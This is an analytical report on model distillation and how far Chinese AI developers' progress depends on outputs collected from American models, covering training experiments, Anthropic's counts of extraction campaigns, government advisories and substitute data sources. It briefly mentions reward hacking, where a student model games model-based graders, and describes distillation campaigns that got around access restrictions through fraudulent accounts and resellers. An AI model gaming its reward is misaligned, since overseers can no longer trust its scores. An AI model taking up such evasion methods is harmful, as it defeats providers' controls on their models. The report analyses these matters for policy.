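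Ma and colleagues also replaced the mathematics specialist with a much stronger outside model, Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. The student's average on two AIME competitions fell to 48.6%, from 50.0% before any of this training. With a variant of the loss that uses the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, training collapsed and the student solved almost no problems. Qwen3's probabilities differed from the student's by almost five times as much as the specialist's had at the start. Qwen3 assigned low probability to most of what the student wrote, so the training mostly penalised the student without showing it anything better that it could do.

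This is relevant to the economists' two equations for learning from a distance. It suggests that a large gap between two models can hinder learning, though the gap that seems to matter is in how they write, which depends only partly on capability. A large gap is less of a problem when the student imitates text. R1's answers helped even a student model with 1.5 billion parameters, which scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o.

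Chinese developers have widely adopted on-policy distillation. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models that used it with several teachers in post-training. According to *UI-MOPD* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 learned from more than ten teachers and matched their probabilities over the full vocabulary. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach with twelve in-house specialist models. This training requires far more access to the teachers than an ordinary API offers. In *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026), for example, the teachers share the student's tokenizer and return probabilities for 32 candidate tokens at every position in the student's answer.

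Closed American models can't serve as teachers here, but they can contribute indirectly if a developer uses their text to train the model it later turns into specialist models.

### How much computing power outputs save

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) expresses results like these as reductions in computing power, which are easier to relate to the race between companies. It compares the Qwen2.5 models that imitated R1 with ordinary models. On GPQA Diamond, the imitators matched models that had used several times as much computing power in pre-training. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, they matched models that had used at least a hundred times as much.

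Epoch AI is cautious about these figures because such a large difference between two tests suggests that the gain depends heavily on what one measures. The broader evidence it finds is only rough. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. But distillation was only one part of its training method, so a factor of six is an upper limit on the savings from distillation. OpenAI's smaller "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than their teachers, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time.

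Epoch AI guesses that distillation can make a developer's computing power go several times further across a broad range of skills, but doubts that this is enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Distillation needs relatively little data, since about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1.

The benefit shrinks as the student model gets smaller. Among models trained on R1's outputs, the AIME score drops from 72.6% at 32 billion parameters to 55.5% at 7 billion and 28.9% at 1.5 billion. Epoch AI warns that developers may tune distilled models to well-known benchmarks, which would exaggerate the gain. It also doubts that imitation alone could produce a model that reasons well across many kinds of tasks, because that typically requires large-scale reinforcement learning.

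### A starting point, or an advantage that grows

Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues in a June 2026 essay that if outputs only give a model its start and the rest of its ability comes from reinforcement learning, a developer that lost access to them might barely slow down. Zyphra trains on other models' outputs, so he has practical experience with the technique and a reason to defend it.

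Millidge agrees that outputs from frontier models are an efficient way to get a model started, but he says the big improvements come afterwards from RLVR, which only needs some initial success to build on. A developer with no teacher model could get that by having its own model try each problem many times, keeping the correct solutions, fine-tuning on those and repeating. He calls this "a bit inefficient" but workable. He says the real difficulties are building varied practice tasks that the model can't cheat on, checking answers reliably and keeping the training system stable, none of which a teacher's worked examples solve.

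A model that starts with a higher success rate needs far fewer attempts to solve a problem. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem, as R1-Zero did. If it succeeds on 1% of attempts, its chance of at least one success is about 15%. If imitation has raised its success rate to 30%, the chance is 99.7%. The weaker model would need almost 570 attempts to reach the same chance, about 35 times as many. That number falls as the model improves, but if its success rate is zero, extra attempts don't help.

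CNAS expects the advantage to grow with further training. A model that starts out better solves more of the problems in RLVR, so it learns from harder ones and develops more sophisticated strategies. The developer can then use the improved model's outputs to pre-train the next one, which starts out better still.

Both sides therefore accept that outputs help at first, but they disagree about whether the benefit lasts. Comparing DeepSeek's intermediate versions of R1 with R1-Zero partly tests this on a large base model. One intermediate version learned from a few thousand worked examples, and the next added reinforcement learning. R1-Zero was trained with reinforcement learning alone.

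| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 59.0% | 66.1% | 57.5% |
| Worked examples, then reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 70.7% | 63.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only (R1-Zero) | 77.9% | 75.8% | 50.0% |

In mathematics, a few thousand worked examples produced most of the gain over the base model's 15.6%, but the model that began with them scored slightly lower than R1-Zero. The same happened in science. In programming, the model given examples scored 13.5 points higher. The evidence therefore favours Millidge on two tests and CNAS on one. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek also rewarded the model given examples for sticking to one language, which slightly lowered its performance, and R1-Zero could write longer answers in the last part of its training.

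Results from small models are more favourable to CNAS. The 32-billion-parameter model that relied on reinforcement learning never matched the one trained by imitation. Guha and colleagues' comparison also includes two models that other teams made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model. This raised its average score from 42.9 to 52.9 in one case and 51.6 in the other, which means much of the improvement came after imitation. But OpenThinker3, which was trained only by imitation, scored higher than both.

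Ma and colleagues observed something like CNAS's cycle without an outside teacher. They used their improved student to make new specialists in mathematics and instruction following, then distilled those specialists into the student. Its overall score rose from 0.94 to 0.99. Gains can evidently build on earlier gains for at least one more round, but a developer can start this process with its own models.

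Nobody has measured the effect of distilled data by training a Chinese company's base model both with and without it. Analysts don't have the model or the data, and CNAS estimates the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Why the strongest model may not be the best teacher

The technology writer Ben Thompson argued that distillation was happening during reinforcement learning and becoming more important. Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, disputed both points in an August 2026 reply, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*.

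In his account, outputs matter mainly in SFT and in mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training in which developers use selected data such as worked reasoning. Outputs are most useful when a model enters a new domain. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead. A developer that is behind could collect prompts of this kind, obtain a frontier model's solutions and use them as a first training set. It would then go through a long process of generating and filtering more data of its own, and then doing a lot of reinforcement learning.

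Lambert doesn't believe that Chinese companies use the strongest American models to grade attempts during reinforcement learning. Anthropic has reported that DeepSeek and others used Claude in a way that resembled this, but he says there were few samples and they were probably used to initialise an internal model or run a small experiment. He calls grades from a model "messy" and says the best models cost too much to use at that scale.

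DeepSeek's experience supports the first objection. Guo and colleagues avoided model-based graders for reasoning problems because of reward hacking, where the student finds answers that score well without being good. They used such graders for general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. They had more success with a model that compares a short answer with a known solution, but this comparison doesn't require a frontier model.

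The cost of grading is easy to underestimate. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training. If they averaged about 8,800 tokens each, as the finished R1's attempts did on contest problems, a grader would have had to read some 47 billion tokens, nearly 12 times as much text as Epoch AI considers enough to distil R1. Reading is cheaper than writing on most price lists, so a rich company might be able to afford this for problems of this size. But attempts at long software tasks, where a capable grader would be most valuable, can run to millions of tokens each.

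For SFT, too, Lambert says the best teacher is often "a smaller, surprising model". He reports that the leading open projects, including OpenThoughts and the Allen Institute's own Olmo, have struggled to update their recipes to use the strongest models. This agrees with the comparison between QwQ and R1. A more capable frontier model is therefore not necessarily more valuable to followers, and a rule that removed the newest model might leave better teachers in place.

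He concludes that distillation is becoming less important because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. This is an informed judgment, but he gives no measurements for the largest models. His conclusion would also need qualifying if training in each new domain had to start with a fresh set of frontier outputs.

### Which skills transfer

The experiments suggest that a model most easily picks up tone, format, and methods for solving problems that its base model already has the knowledge to solve. Skills that require long sequences of actions are harder to learn from text. When Ma and colleagues' student imitated its specialists' written work, it gained all of their advantage in following instructions and 81% in mathematics, but only 65% in software engineering. With on-policy distillation it gained about 95% in software engineering, so the student could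 learn the skill, but not fully from the text alone.

Broad factual knowledge transfers poorly, because each fact needs its own examples. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that involve a lot of recall. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the version of DeepSeek's R1 fine-tuned only on worked examples answered 17.8% of the questions correctly, while R1-Zero answered 30.3% correctly. A developer that wants a more knowledgeable model has to improve its pre-training, which takes data and computing power.

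### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Gudibande and colleagues thought that a student model could hardly outperform the teacher it copies. That is roughly true of students that only imitate a single teacher's text, with some exceptions. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the student scored 81.0% on one test of following instructions, compared with 78.4% for its teacher, but it did worse than the teacher on another. They also applied on-policy distillation to MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters, which then beat its specialist teachers on five of seven tests by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Leads this small could be partly due to chance. More importantly, the student combined the skills of several specialists in one model, which none of its teachers could do.

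Reinforcement learning does not limit a model to its teacher's ability, because the reward depends on whether an answer is correct and no teacher has to know the solution. A follower could use a frontier model's outputs to get started in mathematics or programming and then overtake that model through its own reinforcement learning. This requires problems with checkable answers, a strong base model and a lot of computing power. In fields such as creative writing, where no program can recognise a good answer, a follower has much less to guide it once it has learned what it can from the teacher.

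## How much Chinese developers' progress owes to American outputs

In experiments, training on a stronger model's answers can greatly improve a small model. Measuring how much such answers have helped the leading Chinese models is harder, because only their developers know what they were trained on. Outsiders have to rely on what American companies saw on their own servers, Chinese papers and patents, and indirect signs such as how far Chinese models lag behind American ones.

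### What American companies have counted

OpenAI said in January 2025 that DeepSeek might have used its data without permission to train a rival model, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, Just Security reports. The same month, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts to extract chains of thought, though CNAS notes that Google didn't identify the companies responsible.

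The most detailed figures are in two Anthropic publications, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). In June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba of distillation in a letter to two senators. Anthropic counts exchanges, each consisting of a request to Claude and its reply.

| Published | Company | Period counted | Exchanges with Claude |
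|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | Weeks to months | Over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | Weeks to months | Over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | Weeks to months | Over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
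| September 2026 | Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The February total was more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The September counts come to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times as many. The June count for Alibaba, which covered exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts, overlaps with its September count, so the two can't be added. In September, Anthropic also accused SenseTime and, for a second time, MiniMax, but gave no counts for them.

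### Whether the counts are right

These numbers come from Anthropic, which has reasons to make the problem look large. Chinese models compete with Claude, and Anthropic used both the February disclosure and the June letter to argue for keeping advanced chips from Chinese developers.

Anthropic says it identified the users in February by matching IP addresses, data attached to the requests and shared infrastructure, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched the timing of its public product plans.

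The request totals are probably less reliable than the names of the companies involved. The Chinese companies reach Claude through resellers, and one reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixing distillation with unrelated customers' requests. In September, Anthropic found that some accounts it had linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic had to decide who sent each request, and it may have attributed too many to one company.

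It may also have missed a lot. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service, the request goes to Amazon, and CNAS says the developer may see little or nothing of it. Companies can also get outputs without sending requests themselves. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

The accused companies have mostly not answered. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax hadn't replied when Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reported the first accusations. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported that Alibaba hadn't responded to the Chinese newspaper Global Times in June. It quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who attributed the accusations to anxiety about losing technological dominance and said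 the whole industry uses distillation. Both points could be true even if Anthropic's counts are accurate.

Chinese officials also defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised it in July, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. An American official said the Chinese side was open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. DeepSeek came closest to a denial in its R1 paper, where it said that answers from OpenAI's models were in its pre-training data only because they were on the web. That statement doesn't cover post-training or anything DeepSeek did later.

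The American government has sided with the companies. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on Chinese distillation. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' development strategy.

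According to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), they also allege that DeepSeek used distillation from late 2024 to make training data for R1, and that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o and Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Caixin Global also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic strongly championed the investigation, so the advisory may not be fully independent of the companies' own claims.

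The claim about Kimi K3 is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's September account. Anthropic says that only one of the distillation cases involved its Fable or Mythos models, and that the vast majority of the customer requests Moonshot passed on in one ten-day period went to Opus, an older line.

### From exchanges to tokens

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert converted the February exchange counts into tokens to compare them with known training datasets. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as he assumed, Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges together would total about 150 to 400 billion tokens. He considered this substantial and enough to meaningfully improve a model's post-training. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, and he thought increasing that tenfold would be very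 reasonable.

CNAS compares the same range with Epoch AI's estimate that the entire SFT dataset for DeepSeek-R1 contained 6.4 billion tokens. Even divided among the three accused companies, CNAS says, the tokens from Claude would exceed this by orders of magnitude. An equal division would in fact give each company about 8 to 21 times as much as R1's dataset. The actual division was very unequal:

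| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Tokens on Lambert's assumption | Multiple of R1's SFT data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.75 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | 20 to 51 |

These figures depend on the assumed length of an exchange. R1's 800,000 examples averaged 8,000 tokens if Epoch AI's estimate is right, but simple jobs such as grading an answer need far fewer. In a long programming session, the customer's software usually resends the whole conversation with each request, so a total based on exchanges counts the same text many times. If an exchange contained 1,000 new tokens on average, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected about 16 billion tokens together. That is two and a half times R1's dataset, but a tenth or less of the headline estimate.

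Lambert's assumption gives even larger numbers for September. About 190 million exchanges would contain 1.9 to 4.75 trillion tokens, most of them Alibaba's, or roughly 100 to 240 times Olmo 3's SFT data. Alibaba could have used some of this text in pre-training, which requires far more of it than SFT does, but it seems more likely that the exchanges were shorter than Lambert assumed or that many of them never became training examples.

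### What the companies used the exchanges for

Anthropic's descriptions suggest that many of the exchanges didn't produce a new training example. It attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Z.AI over ten days in June, and says most of them served to clean reasoning that Z.AI had already extracted from Claude. If a developer collects an answer in one exchange and cleans it in three more, the four exchanges produce one training example.

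Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly passed some of their users' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. Moonshot did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Any that it didn't save served customers without improving its model, Kimi.

Alibaba ran a more conventional operation. It added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer, then converted the results into supervised fine-tuning data. At its peak, the operation produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used the data to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

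Alibaba also used Claude to help build its internal systems for developing models and its practice tasks for reinforcement learning, and to help with research on model design. This isn't distillation, because the new model doesn't have to be trained on Claude's text. But a developer that lost access to Claude would lose this help as well as the training data, so an access rule could slow it down more than the value of the data alone suggests.

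Even good training data may add little. Interconnects mentions many cases in which training on a teacher model's outputs unexpectedly made a student model worse, and Lambert considers quantity a crude measure of impact. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. If so, the later exchanges may have added much less than the earlier ones, so 151 million may not have helped much more than 15 million would have.

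In February, Anthropic wrote that the Chinese companies' rapid advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but that the company could not precisely quantify them. A company that sells access to a model can see a customer's requests but not how training on the answers affected the customer's own model.

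### Strong models with few recorded exchanges

DeepSeek's and Moonshot's latest models were about equally capable at the end of 2025, even though Anthropic's February count of exchanges for Moonshot was more than 20 times its count for DeepSeek. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.1, a difference much smaller than Epoch AI's margins of error. This suggests that the number of exchanges did not determine how good a model became. Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next major model, V4, and guessed that a small team had made them without most of the company knowing.

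This argument has a serious gap, because Anthropic can count only requests to Claude, and DeepSeek may have preferred to train on the outputs of another company's model. OpenAI's accusations concern DeepSeek in particular, and the American agencies say that DeepSeek's campaign began in late 2024. DeepSeek also no longer looks like a minor user of Claude. It had 12.1 million exchanges with Claude in two weeks of July 2026, although those came too late to have contributed to the models it released in 2025.

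The dates raise a similar problem for Alibaba. Noah Lebovic, who tests models on computer security, had tested Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus by 24 April 2026, when he published his results. The 151 million exchanges that Anthropic counted took place from May to July, so they can't have helped train those two models. Alibaba may have made many earlier exchanges, but there is no published count of them.

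Lebovic (2026) also found, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, that a Chinese model can surpass its supposed teacher. Lebovic gave models ten tasks in which they had to find and exploit security flaws without help. The flaws weren't public, so the models couldn't have learned them from a benchmark. Z.AI's GLM 5.1, allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6, and Qwen 3.6 Plus often did too. Some of their skill must have come from somewhere else, such as their developers' own reinforcement learning or another teacher.

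Ten tasks from one tester are limited evidence, and the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 still beat GLM 5.1. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that British and American government institutes later tested Kimi K3 in the same field and found that it performed significantly worse than other frontier models.

### What Chinese documents reveal

Direct evidence now comes from Chinese documents as well as American accusations. In November 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use, and that Chinese companies had developed software to automate it.

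Some of the papers describe how researchers used American models' outputs. In November 2024 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it before training smaller Qwen models on it.

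These papers are first-hand confirmation that Chinese developers train on American outputs, but they reveal much less about the most capable Chinese models. The Shanghai dataset was tiny compared with the traffic that Anthropic reports, and Alibaba's paper concerned smaller models. For a third paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents. The paper appeared in February 2026, when GPT-4o was far behind the frontier, so a rule that delayed the newest American models would not have affected the project.

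The government documents also suggest a focus on smaller models. Beijing encourages distillation as a way to put cheap AI into factories, and a national policy package from January 2026 supports it for industrial uses. Reuters found no instruction to distil American models. A factory that needs a small model for one job doesn't need it to match the most advanced models, so some of this distillation has little to do with the race between leading developers.

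The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by more advanced companies. CNAS cites similar comments, including a call by Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, for Chinese AI companies to "break free from their reliance on shortcuts". These people know the industry and have no obvious reason to exaggerate its dependence on foreigners, but they were warning about a tendency and did not estimate its size.

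### Benchmark scores fit more than one explanation

Another approach is to look for signs of distillation in benchmark results. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on technical benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. Distillation could produce this pattern if technical skills are easier to extract. The pattern could also arise because companies with few chips choose to concentrate on skills that customers pay for. CNAS concludes that analysts can't distinguish between these explanations without access to the companies' data.

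Benchmarks may also make Chinese models look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are, because Chinese companies approach them differently from American ones, according to Lambert. The Information reports that Kimi K3 reached the top of a prominent programming leaderboard run by the company Arena, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Arena's chief executive said this challenged the perception that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. The ranking is a reason to take K3 seriously, but it doesn't show where the model's training data came from.

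Outsiders can't train the same Chinese model with and without American outputs to measure how much those outputs contribute. Epoch AI projects, in a figure cited by CNAS, that the cost will exceed $1 billion by 2027, and the distilled data are scattered among several American companies and their resellers. The result might also soon be out of date, because developers keep finding new uses for a teacher model. For example, grading solutions of 10,000 tokens probably provides a different benefit from grading solutions of 10 million.

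CNAS instead infers that distillation helps from the effort companies put into it. The accused companies are competent and compete fiercely with each other, so if distillation weren't helping them, "it would be a remarkable strategic error". This is a good argument that they gain something, but not that they gain a lot. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot would clearly distil Claude even if it helped only a little. Lambert explains why even a small gain might be worthwhile. Chinese companies can't buy as many chips as they would like, and getting around an API ban is far easier than smuggling in tens of thousands of them.

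### How large a share people assign to distillation

No direct measurement exists, so the most informed answers are judgments. Toner told the Senate committee that public information doesn't show clearly how much distillation contributes. She thought the scale of the effort suggested at least some benefit, but that distillation was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies can follow so quickly. In her view, several other factors, some legitimate and some not, were at least as important.

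One illegitimate route is ordinary theft. Toner mentions an attacker who got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and a Chinese national found guilty in January 2026 of taking large amounts of confidential information from Google. Two weeks before her testimony, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies. She doesn't say that any of this material reached a Chinese AI developer. If it did, its effect on the finished model would be very hard to distinguish from the effect of distillation.

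Toner testified before Anthropic published its June and September figures. Those figures might have changed her estimate, but they mostly concern volume.

An American official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters named none of the three, and each side has an interest in having its account believed.

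The two answers can both follow from the same facts, depending on whether the question is what makes Chinese models good or what keeps them near the frontier. In the illustrative model, a follower that owes 20% of its progress to outputs and 60% to its own work would eventually lag twice as far behind without the outputs, even though distillation is only one of several factors in its progress.

For individual models there are only rough guesses. thezvi considers distillation from Claude "clearly part of the story" of Kimi K3 but nowhere near all of it, and he isn't sure the model performs very differently from what one would expect with 2.8 trillion parameters. *America First* also cites a rough estimate for K3 by Gavin Leech, an independent AI researcher who was also working from outside the company, but leaves open how confident Leech would be in it.

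### What the lag can show

Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with lags ranging from four to 14 months. Changes in the lag might show how much Chinese developers learn from American models if they followed changes in access to American outputs, but a steady average can't.

Unfortunately the lag also changes for trivial reasons. OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in April 2025. Three well-known Chinese models came out over the next eight months with scores just below that:

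| Model | Released | ECI | Time since o3's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 145.3 | 3.3 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 145.1 | 6.7 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 144.6 | 7.5 months |

The apparent lag more than doubled while Chinese scores hardly moved. (Epoch AI's minimum is four months, so its method must differ a little from this simple subtraction.) Meanwhile, the American frontier rose to 154 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Someone measuring the lag in July would have concluded that China had nearly caught up, but by December they would have concluded that it was falling back. scaling01 explains that models come out at intervals, so observable progress happens in jumps. A single impressive release is therefore weak evidence that anything about distillation has changed.

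The longer trend is slightly more informative. The traffic Anthropic reported grew nearly twelvefold between February and September 2026. If American outputs were the main driver of Chinese progress, we might expect that progress to have sped up. But thezvi reports that Kimi K3's preliminary, unofficial ECI score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

That counts only somewhat against a dominant role for distillation. Part of the increase in traffic may reflect better detection, and Anthropic looked at more companies the second time. Training also takes time, so the models that benefit most from the exchanges of mid-2026 may not be out yet. Staying on the trend line could even require more outputs each year, in which case a steady trend would hide a growing dependence on them.

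The lag is also only a backward-looking measure. For a pacing rule, the relevant measure is how long the follower would need to reach today's frontier if the frontier stood still, which scaling01 calls the forward-looking gap. That depends on what the follower could do with its own researchers and chips.

### Whether followers spend less on experiments

Company accounts offer a different kind of test. Most of the computing power that an AI company uses for research and development goes into experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released, rather than the final training run that produces the released model. A company that can learn from the frontier what works should be able to skip some of the experiments, so final runs should make up a larger share of its spending on R&D computing.

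In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) of Epoch AI examined the spending that MiniMax and Z.AI had to disclose after going public in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each company's final training runs from the computing power its models needed, and compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

| Company | Spending on R&D computing | Share spent on final training runs |
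|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.AI (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax fits the prediction, since its share was more than twice OpenAI's and it was the heaviest user of Claude in Anthropic's February disclosure. Z.AI doesn't clearly fit, because Z.AI was well behind the frontier but its share was close to OpenAI's.

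MiniMax's result also depends heavily on one uncertain estimate. About 40% of its estimated spending on final runs went to Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, almost the same as Z.AI's. Denain and Wu call this a lower bound because they removed Hailuo's training from the final runs but couldn't remove the experiments behind it from the total. They consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the margins of error are so wide.

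Better data would be of limited help, because a company can also avoid experiments by reading papers, hearing rumours or studying how a competitor's model behaves. MiniMax's figures also may not cover the same period as its campaign, since they end in September 2025 and Anthropic hasn't said when the campaign began. The testing company Andon Labs found that Z.AI's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu mention this as a possible sign of distillation but give it little weight, and the model could also have learned it from AI-written text on the web.

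## What developers can use when an American model is closed to them

A Chinese developer that loses access to Claude still needs training data and can get it in at least seven ways. The third premise, that followers can't replace the outputs they lose, is true only if all of these ways are much worse, slower or more expensive.

| Substitute | Main cost | Time before it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
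| Another closed model | API fees, or the price of getting around a block | Days | A wider rule could close it too |
| Open-weight models | Chips to run them | Days | They trail the best closed models |
| Outputs already collected | Almost nothing | None | They cover only the questions already asked |
| A domestic rival's model | API fees or chips | Until the rival's next release | The rival is rarely far ahead |
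| Paid experts | Fees and wages | Months | Large datasets cost too much |
| A parent company's data | Sorting and cleaning | Weeks to months | They contain little worked reasoning |
| Own reinforcement learning | Chips and practice tasks | Months | The model must already succeed sometimes |

The times are rough estimates, and the effect also depends heavily on how many developers lose access at once. A company that loses one American model can still train on the outputs of other models. If every Chinese developer lost access to all American models, the Chinese open-weight models they fell back on would probably also improve more slowly, since American companies accuse several of the makers of those models of distilling American ones.

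### Other models as teachers

Another closed model is the quickest replacement. The developer only has to send its prompts to a different API, and CNAS notes that services such as OpenRouter offer many companies' models through a single API. When Anthropic launched a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. That was a switch between two Claude models, though, and opening thousands of accounts with a new provider would take longer. Moonshot has reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models. A block by one American company therefore does little to hinder a determined developer that can still use the other companies' models.

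Open-weight models have some advantages over closed ones as teachers. A developer that runs the teacher itself sees the model's full reasoning and probabilities, which can make on-policy distillation possible. It can also use the teacher as a grader. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast with Lambert, Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect says a grader should ideally run on the same processors as the student or very close to them, because a slow one holds up training. The drawback is the hardware required. Brand says just loading Kimi K3 takes a whole server of Nvidia's B300 chips.

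Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, but they may not be worse teachers. In the OpenThoughts experiments, the stronger model wasn't always the better teacher. Lambert says he doesn't know whether training on unlimited reasoning from Claude or Gemini would make the Allen Institute's Olmo smarter.

Lambert and Brand, who both work on open models and oppose government action against distillation, concede that Chinese companies use strong American models for some of their supervised fine-tuning data. Lambert thinks this saves them a few months in a field where the American models are far ahead. If he is right, losing access to those models would delay a trailing developer by a few months in each new field.

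A developer that loses access to an American model would lose less if it had already collected the model's outputs. Suppose each of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba contained only 1,000 new tokens. If Alibaba saved them all, it has 151 billion tokens, about 24 times the SFT data for DeepSeek-R1, and can reuse them to train successive models. But the collection can't include good solutions to problems that Claude couldn't yet solve in mid-2026. The developer also can't use old answers to clean next year's data or grade next year's attempts, because both jobs require a model that reads new text.

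### Paid experts

American AI companies still buy a lot of training material produced by people. The newsletter Interconnected (not Lambert's Interconnects) describes how vendors such as Scale, Surge and Mercor pay software engineers and management consultants to label and evaluate data, then sell the results to OpenAI or Anthropic for millions of dollars.

CNAS says that this industry and the business of building practice environments for reinforcement learning are both relatively underdeveloped in China, and suggests that Chinese developers may depend on distillation for that reason. Interconnected reports a similar impression from visits to most of the leading Chinese laboratories in the first half of 2026. One team had tried Chinese data vendors and found them a waste of time because the quality was poor. In *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, Lambert tells Shao that he heard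 much the same on his own visits, and that some laboratories said they did part of this work themselves.

Interconnected predicts that China's expert-data industry wouldn't stay weak, because selling expert data is a low-margin business that is easy to enter, and Chinese suppliers would appear once there was demand. It calls a permanent end to distillation a "temporary setback" for the companies that rely on it. If supply does follow demand, that is also a reason to doubt CNAS's inference. Chinese companies have little reason to pay experts while Claude's answers are cheap, so the weak data industry could be a result of distillation as much as a cause.

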